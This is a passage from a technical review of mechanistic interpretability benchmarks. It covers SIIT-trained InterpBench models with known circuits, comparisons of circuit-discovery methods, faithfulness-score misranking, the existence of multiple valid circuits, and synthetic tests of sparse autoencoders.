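If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0), then taking the program's first variable from the source makes it compute 1 AND 1, which is true. The network takes $h_1 = 0.45$ from the source and keeps $h_2 = 0.5$ from the base. The total is 0.95, so it outputs "false". The network and the program give different outputs on 6 of the 32 possible swaps, so their agreement under intervention is 81.25%. A single training update raises it to 100%.

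If the IIT loss reaches zero, swapping any assigned component has exactly the effect the program predicts. But IIT never swaps components that have no assigned variable, so they can still influence the output.

Gupta and colleagues illustrate this gap with a program that returns $3x + 2$ and a network with three components, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Suppose the network adds up its components' outputs, and the circuit component computes $3x + 2$ while the others compute $x$ and $-x$. The last two cancel, so the network's output is always right. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, replacing the circuit component's base value with its source value gives 17 + 1 − 1 = 17, which matches the program's output after the same swap. The network therefore passes IIT's test perfectly. But swapping the component that computes $x$ gives 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, when the right answer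 for the base is 5.

Their strict version, SIIT, adds a penalty for this. Write $N$ for the network, $P$ for the program, $b$ for the base, $s$ for the source and $y_b$ for the right answer on the base. A subscript such as $C \leftarrow s$ means that $C$ takes its value from the source. With $\ell$ as the measure of error, the three losses are

$$L_{\text{behaviour}} = \sum_b \ell\big(N(b),\, y_b\big)$$

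$$L_{\text{IIT}} = \sum_{b,s} \ell\big(N_{C \leftarrow s}(b),\, P_{V \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \ell\big(N_{U \leftarrow s}(b),\, y_b\big)$$

Here $C$ is the component assigned to variable $V$, and $U$ is a component outside the circuit.

- The behaviour loss penalises wrong answers on ordinary inputs.
- The IIT loss penalises a circuit component that doesn't play the role of its assigned variable.
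- The strict loss penalises a component outside the circuit if its value affects the answer.

The strict loss still lets an outside component add a constant to the output, because swapping a constant for itself changes nothing.

The original procedure also swaps only one outside component at a time. Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, speculate that two such components could learn to back each other up. As with $x_1$ OR $x_2$, swapping either one alone would then have no effect, but swapping both would. They instead include each outside component in a swap with probability one half, so training often swaps several together.

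### InterpBench and its checks

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers trained with SIIT. The circuits for 85 of them come from compiled Tracr programs, and the other follows a simplified IOI circuit. GPT-4 generated 26 of the programs, and the other 59 came from TracrBench, an existing collection. The tasks include removing repeated tokens, flagging spam by its keywords and computing the fraction of "x" tokens.

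Gupta and colleagues ran their checks mainly on 16 of the models. They trained each one until, on inputs held back from training, it matched the program on every swap inside the circuit and gave the right answer on every swap outside it. During training, they swapped one outside component at a time, and they adopted Anders and Garriga-Alonso's change only for later models.

In several networks trained without the strict loss for comparison, components outside the circuit had large effects on the output. In the SIIT networks, which were trained with it, swapping any one outside component changed at most 9% of outputs, and usually none.

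However, the answer key's circuit for the program that returns its input unchanged includes a component whose replacement had no measurable effect. A discovery method that left this component out would lose points, even though its description of the network would be accurate.

Gupta and colleagues also compared their models with transformers trained normally on the same tasks. They ran ACDC at a range of thresholds, ablated everything it rejected, and recorded the remaining accuracy. The middle column gives the correlation between each kind of model's accuracies and those of the normally trained models, averaged over five tasks. The right column gives the KL divergence between their weight distributions for one task.

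| How the model was made | Correlation with normal training | Distance between weight distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr | 0.57 | 6.87 |
| SIIT | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| IIT without the strict loss | 0.86 | 0.12 |

SIIT models resemble normally trained ones much more closely than compiled models do. Gupta and colleagues consider the gap between SIIT and IIT too small to interpret. The normally trained models are also tiny networks, each trained on one toy task, so the comparison is little evidence of whether SIIT models resemble language models. The weight distributions are weaker evidence than the correlations, because shuffling a network's weights would leave their distribution unchanged.

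### Five discovery methods against the key

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 models to compare five ways of finding circuits: ACDC, edge attribution patching (EAP), EAP-IG (which builds on the simpler EAP), and two versions of subnetwork probing. One version of subnetwork probing trains a mask over the network's components, and the other trains a mask over its connections. The researchers scored each method by AUROC, which here is the chance that a connection in the circuit ranks above one outside it.

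The table compares ACDC with the other methods. The middle column is the chance that a random AUROC from ACDC's 16 results is higher than a random one from the other method's results, so 0.5 means no difference.

| Method compared with ACDC | Chance that ACDC scores higher | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.910 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.742 | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 0.555 | 0.099 |
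| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.541 | 0.028 |

ACDC clearly beat EAP and the component version of subnetwork probing. Earlier tests, which relied largely on circuits that researchers had found by hand, had not shown a clear winner between ACDC and subnetwork probing. Some of ACDC's lead over subnetwork probing may come from the scoring. The component version selects only components, not connections, so Gupta and colleagues counted every connection between two selected components as selected, which can add false connections even when the components are right.

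They conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC, but a *p*-value of 0.099 from 16 models shows only that the test did not detect a difference. The result for the connection version of subnetwork probing is also fragile, because its *p*-value of 0.028 would not be significant after correcting for the study's ten pairwise comparisons. This row has the smallest difference but a lower *p*-value than EAP-IG. A paired test can produce this pattern because it compares two methods model by model and can detect a small advantage if it is consistent. The paper names an unpaired test, but its *p*-values look like those of a paired one.

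The models themselves may handicap methods that use gradients. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to 100% agreement. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give EAP's score for a connection from component $u$ to component $v$ as

$$(x_u - x_u')^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v}$$

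where $x_u$ and $x_u'$ are $u$'s activations on the original and alternative prompts, and $L$ is the measure of performance on the task. Shrinking every gradient by the same factor would leave the ranking unchanged, so small gradients matter only if they shrink unevenly. This can happen where the output has gone flat. Like integrated gradients, EAP-IG is less affected by flat stretches, which would explain why it did well here. EAP's poor result may therefore say more about how Gupta and colleagues trained these networks than about how EAP performs on language models.

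Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, later reran the five methods on 16 models, 15 of them from InterpBench, and got a different ranking. EAP-IG had the highest median AUROC when they scored every method at ten fixed circuit sizes, but ACDC had the highest when they used every available threshold. The next table gives the medians for the all-threshold scoring, along with precision (the share of selected connections that are correct) and recall (the share of correct connections that the method selects), both measured when a method may select no more connections than the true circuit contains.

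| Method | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.562 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.855 | 0.500 | 0.473 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.848 | 0.500 | 0.362 |

EAP, the weakest method in the original study, came close to the best in the later one. The two studies used different sets of models and different ways of turning scores into circuits, so it isn't clear which change helped EAP.

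A method can also have an AUROC near 1 without recovering the circuit. Suppose that 5 of a network's 100 connections belong to the circuit, and a method ranks them 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 9th and 10th. The AUROC is 0.979, because only 10 of the 475 pairs of a true and a false connection are in the wrong order. But the top five connections include only three of the true ones. The median circuit in the benchmark is about as sparse as this one, with 5.7% of the connections.

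The methods err mostly by leaving out true connections. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports that omissions made up 75% of EAP-IG's errors on InterpBench and 72% of EAP's. Some of the omitted connections may be ones that the key includes but the network hardly uses, like those of the component with no measurable effect.

### How well the circuits are known

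SIIT makes the circuit correct for the kind of swap used in training, but other ablations can give results that conflict with it. In eight of the 16 main models, setting a component outside the circuit to zero changed some outputs. The effect was largest in a model that subtracts the fraction of closing brackets from the fraction of opening ones, where zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed 75% of outputs. In the spam detector, zeroing any circuit component changed no outputs, but zeroing one component outside the circuit changed 10% of them.

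Gupta and colleagues accept that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. Zeroing a component removes any constant that the strict loss permits, which could explain some of these effects.

Constants can't easily explain the mean-ablation results. Replacing one component outside the circuit with its average hardly ever changed the output, but replacing all of them at once often did. With only the circuit intact, median accuracy on the 14 classification tasks was about 90%, and the lowest was 63%. On the fraction task, where the correct answer lies between 0 and 1, 71% of outputs were off by more than 0.1.

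Gupta and colleagues suggest that ablating many components together produces unfamiliar activations. But if the components outside the circuit were constant, replacing them with their averages would change nothing. Some of them probably vary with the input, and the network seems to rely on them jointly. Backup behaviour of the kind that Anders and Garriga-Alonso describe would produce this pattern, though nobody has shown that it is the cause. Such joint reliance could also lower the correct circuit's faithfulness score, and *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) uses InterpBench to test how often a worse circuit scores higher.

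The known circuit is also fairly coarse. Training assigns variables to whole attention heads and MLP blocks, so it doesn't determine how a head computes its variable. In the IOI model, each step of the circuit takes up an entire layer. The losses are computed by swapping components rather than connections, so they constrain the connections only indirectly, even though AUROC is calculated over connections.

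Many of InterpBench's 86 models are similar to one another. Tan and colleagues dropped 48 whose circuits duplicated those of eight others, and one whose released file was defective. Dozens of the tasks apply a single function, such as square or sine, to each number, which Tracr can compile into one MLP layer. Anders and Garriga-Alonso reviewed the 17 models available at the time and thought some tasks were pure memorisation.

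Adding harder programs is difficult. Tan and colleagues tried SIIT on 30 more TracrBench programs, and 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour. Any collection built this way will therefore favour programs that are easy to train into a network. Training can also be slow. Mueller and colleagues spent 70 hours on one high-end GPU training their own version of the small IOI model, which has six layers of four heads each.

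### Several circuits in one network

Each InterpBench model performs only one task, whereas a language model uses the same components for many. Anders and Garriga-Alonso trained transformers to perform several tasks, such as checking whether brackets balance and removing duplicate tokens. A label at the start of each input specifies the task, and one attention head is assigned to read it. The circuits share MLP blocks but not attention heads. The researchers hoped that individual neurons would take on several unrelated roles, as they often do in language models, but did not have time to check.

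*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) studies circuits that overlap more, in a much simpler network that isn't a transformer. The network has ten inputs and ten outputs, and each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights drawn at random between 0 and 3. It is too narrow to give each input its own parameters, so the circuits have to share them. The researchers chose what the network should compute, but it learned how to do so in training.

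Other successors still have one circuit per model but use it for a different purpose. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) gives AI agents a known circuit and has them explain what each component does. Tan and colleagues trained a network on 25 models with known circuits to predict the circuits of new models, and it reached a median AUROC of 0.946. They kept related programs out of the test set, but all the circuits came from Tracr and SIIT, so the network could have learned quirks of how those circuits are made that language models don't share.

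Anders and Garriga-Alonso intended their models as a test for sparse autoencoders, but foresaw that failures would be hard to interpret. If an autoencoder doesn't find the features the program calls for, the autoencoder may be bad, or SIIT may have produced a network that doesn't represent those features as planned.

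## Whether faithfulness scores find the known circuit

If a good ablation score means that a method has found the right circuit, methods that score well on language models should also recover the circuit in a network where it is known. MIB, by Mueller and colleagues, allows a first comparison because it reports CMD (lower is better) for language models and AUROC for a small model with a known IOI circuit. All the figures below are for the IOI task.

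| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP, alternative prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP, mean | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Exact patching measures how much the logit difference changes when one connection carries its value from the alternative prompt, which takes a separate run for every connection. EAP and EAP-IG estimate the same change from gradients. Exact patching has the best score on GPT-2, but it ranks the connections of the known circuit worse than random scores do. EAP-IG does well in all three columns.

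The two results for exact patching come from different networks, and MIB gives no CMD for the network with the known circuit, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Mueller and colleagues also used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow. They add that exact patching scores connections one at a time, which may not predict the effect of ablating many together. But EAP and EAP-IG also score connections separately, so this can't explain why they did so much better. Reversing the exact method's ranking would give an AUROC of 0.72, so something systematic, such as the treatment of negative effects, may have lowered the true connections in the ranking.

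MIB reports all three scores for ten methods. The rank correlation between performance on AUROC and performance on CMD, calculated from the published figures, is −0.03 for GPT-2 and 0.65 for Qwen. With only one planted network, these correlations are weak evidence, but they give no reason to assume that a method with a good CMD on one model finds true circuits.

Part of the mismatch comes from the replacement values. MIB computes CMD using activations from the alternative prompt as replacements, and every method with a CMD of 0.03 or less on GPT-2 used the same kind of replacement in its search. When EAP used averages instead, its CMD on GPT-2 worsened from 0.03 to 0.29, while its AUROC improved from 0.73 to 0.78.

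A competition built on MIB drew eight new circuit-discovery methods from three teams. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports CMDs as low as 0.01 for these methods but no AUROC on the known circuit. The competition therefore provides no evidence that the new methods find true connections more reliably than earlier ones.

### Equal-sized circuits in the wrong order

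A cleaner test compares circuits within the same network. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng and colleagues did this for 14 tasks. Ten used InterpBench models with known circuits. The other four used pretrained language models, and researchers had already proposed circuits for them: IOI, Greater-Than (completing a year so that it is later than one already mentioned), Docstring (completing Python documentation) and Acronym.

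They took each known or proposed circuit as a reference and made altered copies by replacing some of its components or connections with the same number from outside the circuit, so no copy had an advantage in size. The changes ranged from a single swap to 75% of the circuit.

Every circuit received two scores. Faithfulness, $F$, was the negative KL divergence between the model's output probabilities and the circuit's, so higher was better. Geng and colleagues computed it with resample, mean and zero ablation. The other score, $Q$, was the share of answers on separate prompts for which the circuit agreed with the model, always under resample ablation. (For Greater-Than, $Q$ counted any valid later year.) A pair of circuits $B$ and $W$ is misranked if

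$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F(W) > F(B)$$

A pair is misranked when the circuit that reproduces fewer of the model's answers gets the better faithfulness score. If $F$ were unrelated to $Q$, about half of all pairs would be misranked, ignoring ties. The table gives the share of misranked pairs among the altered copies.

| Task | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
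| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |
| Ten InterpBench models, range | 0.7–16.3% | 1.1–21.6% | 8.4–70.2% |

On Greater-Than, switching from resample to zero ablation made using faithfulness to identify the circuit with the higher $Q$ no better than chance. The errors were also larger. In the pretrained models, the median gap in $Q$ between misranked circuits was 14 percentage points under zero ablation, compared with 1 point under resample ablation.

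The comparisons most relevant to known circuits pair an InterpBench reference with one of its altered copies. Each kind of ablation had 1,769 such pairs. Under zero ablation, 364 of the copies scored better on faithfulness than the known circuit, even though their $Q$ was at least 5 points lower. This happened once under mean ablation and never under resample ablation.

Geng and colleagues then compared circuits from discovery methods. They ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and the connection version of subnetwork probing 30 times each on every task, and cut the circuits to the size of the reference. In the pretrained models, resample faithfulness misranked between 13.2% (subnetwork probing) and 24.4% (EAP-IG) of the pairs of circuits from the same method.

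Most of these mistakes would matter little to a researcher. The median gap in $Q$ was 0.67 points, and only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs were 5 or more points apart. Each $Q$ came from 100 prompts with three sets of replacement activations, so on IOI a gap of 0.67 points is two answers out of 300. Geng and colleagues set no minimum gap for these rates, so some pairs may be misranked only because of which prompts were in the test.

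### A yardstick that is also an ablation score

$Q$ measures how a circuit behaves under resample ablation, so it is not ground truth either. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit could match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism. When $F$ uses zero ablation, a misranking shows that the two procedures disagree, and someone who trusted zero ablation could blame resample ablation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a case in which zero and resample ablation led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

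There is some reason to trust $Q$ for the InterpBench models. The known circuits agreed with the model on 97% to 100% of answers, and the altered copies generally did worse as more of the circuit was replaced. In one model, average agreement fell from 98.8% for the known circuit to 10.1% for copies with 75% of the circuit replaced. But InterpBench trains its models with the same kind of swap that resample ablation uses, so the known circuits were almost certain to score well.

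The support is weaker for pretrained models. The proposed Docstring circuit agreed with the model on only 34% of answers, and the circuits from subnetwork probing averaged 37%.

InterpBench also makes it possible to judge a copy without ablation, by how much of the known circuit it retains. Geng and colleagues used this measure to check that $Q$ behaves sensibly, but not to decide which circuit in a pair was better. Using it that way would require some care, because the answer keys describe components more reliably than connections. For one model, the key translates into 30 connections, but reproducing the known circuit's output took all 587 connections that leave the circuit's components.

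Misrankings that occur when both scores use resample ablation must have a different cause. They may arise because $F$ compares probabilities while $Q$ compares only the final answers. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 51% and "John" 49%. Circuit A gives them 49% and 51%, and circuit B gives them 95% and 5%. Circuit A has a KL divergence of about 0.001 but the wrong answer, while circuit B has the right answer but a divergence of 0.80, so $F$ ranks A higher and $Q$ ranks B higher. If most prompts were like this one, the pair would count as misranked, although A is arguably the better description of the model.

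### Putting the original signals back

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking partly to what they call context distortion. During an ablation test, the components inside the circuit compute as usual, but some of their inputs are replacement values, which creates a distribution shift inside the network. One circuit may score higher than another because these unusual inputs disrupt it less.

To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs from the discovery methods, all with a gap in $Q$ of at least 0.5 points. For each pair, they kept the circuits the same but restored some of the signals from outside the circuits to their values in the intact model on the same prompt. If the replaced signals had caused the misranking, restoring them should put the better circuit first.

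In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one choice of signals reversed the ranking, both on the prompts used for the search and on separate ones. These included 49 of the 50 pairs from resample ablation, so taking replacement values from real prompts doesn't prevent the problem. In 60 pairs, restoring the inputs of about 5% of the components that had lost any, typically just one component, was enough to reverse the ranking.

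The success rate is less impressive than it looks because the search could try up to 50 random choices of signals for each pair. If every try had an independent 10% chance of reversing the order, at least one would succeed 99.5% of the time. Testing on separate prompts rules out reversals that happened by chance on the search prompts, but it doesn't correct for the number of tries. A useful control would have been to run the same search on pairs that faithfulness had ranked correctly. If 50 tries could also reverse most of those, restoring signals would be changing the rankings arbitrarily rather than correcting them. Geng and colleagues say they ran no matched random controls, and they accept that restored signals may give a circuit information it would not have computed itself. Their experiment is good evidence that a circuit's surroundings can determine which of two circuits scores higher,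 but it can't show how many misrankings have this cause.

### More than one circuit that works

MIB's AUROC relies on the assumption that a network has one right circuit to find. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough to try every possible circuit. One network had two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons, and it computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. When run by themselves, 85 of its subnetworks got every answer right.

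Méloux and colleagues then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate that fits its activations, and found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit. They also worked in the other direction. A network can compute XOR in more than one way, such as by checking for "at least one input but not both" or for "only the first or only the second". They chose two algorithms and searched for neurons that could represent each algorithm's variables under the kind of swap used in IIT. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and there were 159 ways to fit them into the network.

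Larger networks had many more explanations. In experiments with various logic gates, when the search started from circuits, the median number of explanations found rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, a section of the last few layers contained 3,209 valid circuits.

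These counts overstate the number of rival mechanisms. If ten connections could each be present or absent without affecting any answer, a single mechanism would count as 1,024 circuits. The two algorithms that both passed the swap test are harder to dismiss. InterpBench's training makes a network pass this test for the planted algorithm but doesn't by itself prevent another algorithm from passing.

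Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2. They argue that scoring methods against Tracr or InterpBench circuits assumes there is a single correct explanation. Their search trains a mask over the connections and penalizes reusing connections from earlier circuits. For IOI, it found two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections that always chose the right name when everything else was replaced with zeros. The two shared only 96 connections, 4.1% of all the connections that appeared in at least one of them. After 20 searches, just 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

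Removing either of the two circuits from the model lowered accuracy to about 46%, roughly what guessing between the two names would give, even though more than 90% of the other circuit's connections were still in place. Finding both circuits therefore doesn't show that GPT-2 contains many independent mechanisms for IOI. When Chen and colleagues banned three particular connections, the search also no longer found a circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task, although it still found good circuits for each of the two sentence patterns separately.

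The amount of overlap also depends on how closely a circuit must match the model. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with two aims. When the circuit only had to choose the right name, the lowest overlap between two IOI circuits was 6%. When it had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest overlap was 34%. Some of the variety among circuits therefore arises because they only have to reproduce a small part of what the model does.

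Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) interpret such variety differently in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They studied induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence, in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits, running it three times on each model with each of five prompt sets, which differed in how common their words were.

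In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits from the same set. Yet on one another's test prompts, the circuits had 99% to 102% of the accuracy they had on their own prompts. The connections common to at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC picks one of many interchangeable versions of the same mechanism. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests distinguished the rules in all six models they used.

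But the connections common to all five sets recovered only 14% of the circuits' accuracy in the largest model, so the shared mechanism isn't a fixed list of essential connections. The analysis also treats each connection as a single unit, so it could miss differences between word positions or between features within a component.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that a common scoring rule hides this variation. The rule keeps every connection that leaves a component if at least one of them belongs to the circuit. In the largest model, applying this rule to the connections shared by all five sets gave accuracy 85 percentage points higher than keeping only those connections. Geng and colleagues used a similar rule to expand an InterpBench key from 30 connections to 587. A good score under this rule is evidence that the circuit has the right components, but weak evidence that it has the right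 connections.

Alternatives may be more common for some questions than for others. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested groups of neurons in pretrained models from three families. Alternative groups were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

### What a mark against one circuit means

Suppose a network has 100 connections and two circuits that can each do the task. Each circuit has ten connections, two of which are in both. The answer key lists only one of the circuits, and a discovery method finds the other. The method's precision and recall are both 20%. If it ranks the connections in its circuit above all the others, with random order within each group, its expected AUROC is 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, even though the circuit it found can do the task.

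Under a fairer answer key, a method would have to find only the connections that appear in every valid circuit, and only connections that appear in none would count as errors. Researchers would need to know all the valid circuits to write this key, and Méloux and colleagues could list them only for tiny networks. The key would also be too lenient, since a method could mix pieces of two circuits into a set that doesn't work and still get a perfect score.

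Whether an unlisted circuit should get credit also depends on the claim made about it, which may be that the circuit can do the task alone or that the intact model relies on it. A new IOI circuit may be able to do the task alone even if it overlaps little with Wang and colleagues' circuit.

This defence is weaker for InterpBench. Its strict loss is close to the suggestion by Méloux and colleagues that leaving a component out should require a causal justification. Training with that loss could still leave in place backup components or alternative sets of connections between the circuit's own components.

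Exact patching received an AUROC of 0.28 in MIB, and it is unlikely to have scored this low because it found a valid alternative to the known circuit. Suppose it had ranked an alternative circuit first, one that shared no connections with the known circuit, and had put all other connections in random order. For the AUROC to be 0.28, the alternative would have to contain 44% of all the connections outside the known circuit.

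## Testing sparse autoencoders on data with known features

With a known circuit, researchers can check whether an explanation names the right components, but not whether it correctly describes the information inside them. For that, many researchers use sparse autoencoders. An SAE takes one of a model's activation vectors, $x$, and computes

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

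The list $h$ usually has many more entries than $x$, but most of them are zero for any one input. Researchers call these entries latents. Each latent has its own direction, which is a column of $W_D$, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ adds up the directions of the active latents in proportion to their strength. In the basic design, training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j h_j$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises active latents. Some newer designs drop the second term and keep only the strongest latents. In both cases, researchers hope that each latent will match one feature the model uses, such as "this text is in French".

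Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers can't train an SAE to match them directly. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that they optimise reconstruction and sparsity instead, which can favour the wrong latents. Suppose a model's activation is $m$ for most mammals and $m + p$ for pigs, where $m$ and $p$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. Two different SAEs can reconstruct both cases perfectly. The first has one latent for $m$ and one for $p$, and their strengths on a pig text add up to 2. The second has one latent for $m$ and one for the combined direction $(m + p)/\sqrt{2}$, and its total on the same text is only about 1.41. Training for sparsity therefore favours the second SAE, even though its "mammal" latent stays off for pigs. Researchers call this feature absorption.

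SAEBench therefore adds other scores, including these five:

- Sparse probing picks the few latents whose activity differs most between texts with and without a concept, and measures how accurately a simple classifier can detect the concept from them.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) zeroes the latents most closely tied to one class, such as a profession, and measures how much more this hurts that class's classifier than the classifiers for other classes.
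- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two concepts, such as profession and gender, and measures how much of the confusion disappears when the latents for the unwanted concept are zeroed.
- Automated labelling has a language model describe a latent from example texts, then measures how well a language model can use the description to predict which other texts activate it.
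- RAVEL tests whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, and leave others alone, such as which language Parisians speak.

### Activations made from known directions

Anders and Garriga-Alonso had worried that an SAE could fail on a network with a planted circuit because the network didn't represent the planned features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, avoid this problem by leaving out the network and generating the activations themselves:

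1. Draw 16,384 random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, one for each feature, and adjust them to reduce their overlap. At most 768 directions can be perpendicular to one another, so some overlap remains.
2. Give each feature a probability of being active, from 0.4 for the most common down to 0.0005 for the rarest.
3. Draw a random number for each feature, and activate the feature if the number exceeds a threshold set by its probability. The random numbers are correlated, so some features tend to be active together.
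4. Apply a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 family trees. A child can be active only if its parent is, and at most one child of the same parent can be active at a time.
5. Draw a strength $c_i$ for each active feature, and add everything up.

With $d_i$ for the direction of feature $i$ and $b$ for a constant vector, the activation is

$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b$$

If feature 1 stood for "dog" and its child, feature 2, for "golden retriever", an activation with only these two might be $5d_1 + 4d_2 + b$. A typical activation has about 34 active features. The SAE trains on 200 million such activations without being given the directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend an SAE with only 4,096 latents, because they expect real language models to have more features than any SAE has latents.

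They measure recovery with matched cosine similarity and F1. For matched cosine similarity, they pair each latent with a different true feature so that the directions agree as closely as possible overall, then average the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs. For F1, they treat each latent as a detector for the feature closest to it in direction. If a feature is active in 100 activations and its latent is active in 120, including 90 of those 100, then precision is 0.75, recall is 0.90 and F1 is 0.82. A latent can have exactly the right direction and still be active at the wrong times, so an SAE can do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

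Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1, about 0.88, while classifiers trained on the same activations with the correct labels averaged 0.974. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries, so the first latents have to reconstruct the activation without the rest. Matching pursuit SAEs, which pick their latents one at a time, had the best reconstruction but recovered the known features poorly. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs' reconstruction improved and their recovery got worse, apparently because they used chance overlaps between feature directions.

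Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a "lower-bound test" because SAEs that fail on data built to suit them are unlikely to work on real language models. That is reasonable, but some of the failure comes from the SAE's small size. An SAE with a quarter as many latents as there are features can often reduce its reconstruction error by blending several features into one latent. The researchers accept this and regard it as the problem that better SAEs should solve.

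### Five architectures and one perfect SAE

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses SynthSAEBench to check the scores in SAEBench, which Chanin helped develop. He trained 35 SAEs, using five architectures at seven sparsity levels, and built a perfect one from the true directions and activations of the 4,096 most common features. He then made artificial versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR. Automated labelling and RAVEL need real text, so he could not test them this way.

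The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the two measures of recovery across the 35 trained SAEs. The number of latents is the number the classifier may use in sparse probing, or the number set to zero in TPP and SCR. Chanin treats 10 as standard for TPP and SCR, although Karvonen and colleagues focused on 20.

| Score | Latents | Correlation with matched cosine similarity | Correlation with F1 |
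|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Even with 10 latents, where SCR looks acceptable, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents, better SAEs tended to score worse. This may be because the test zeroes a fixed number of latents. If a perfect SAE represents the unwanted concept with a single latent, the test will also zero many others, some of which the classifier may need.

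At its standard setting, TPP did not correlate with matched cosine similarity and correlated negatively with F1. Its correlation with matched cosine similarity was higher when tested on features the SAE had no room for (0.42) than on features the SAE should have learned (−0.03).

Sparse probing did best. Its correlation with matched cosine similarity reached 0.87 when the concept was a combination of features, such as "capital L or lowercase l". But sparse probing can't distinguish good SAEs from very good ones. With 16 latents, its accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, even though their matched cosine similarities ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

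Chanin counts a score as successful if it tracks either measure of recovery, which is lenient. When an SAE has more active latents, its matched cosine similarity tends to stay level or rise, while its F1 usually falls. A score that only counted active latents might therefore pass. TPP with 500 latents and sparse probing with 16 both show this pattern, correlating positively with one measure and negatively with the other. SCR with 500 latents correlates negatively with both, so it fails whichever measure is used.

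Chanin repeated the check on three variants of the artificial data, including one in which features are active more often. The correlation between standard SCR and matched cosine similarity ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. Each variant had only five trained SAEs, which weakens the evidence that the correlation is unstable. Swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking of five lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.90.

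### Noise, and scores that fall during training

The rest of the audit used a real language model, Gemma 2, so it doesn't depend on the artificial data. Chanin scored one finished SAE five times with different random seeds. The SAE was the same each time, so any variation came from the scoring. To be 95% confident that two SAEs differ when each has been scored once, he calculates that the gap should be at least

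$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation across the five runs. (The factor 2.78 is larger than the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$.) For standard TPP, the average score was 0.025 and $s$ was 0.010, so the gap would have to be about 0.039, which is more than the score itself. For a version of sparse probing called sae-probes, which uses 113 datasets instead of five, a gap of 0.004 was enough when the classifier could use one latent.

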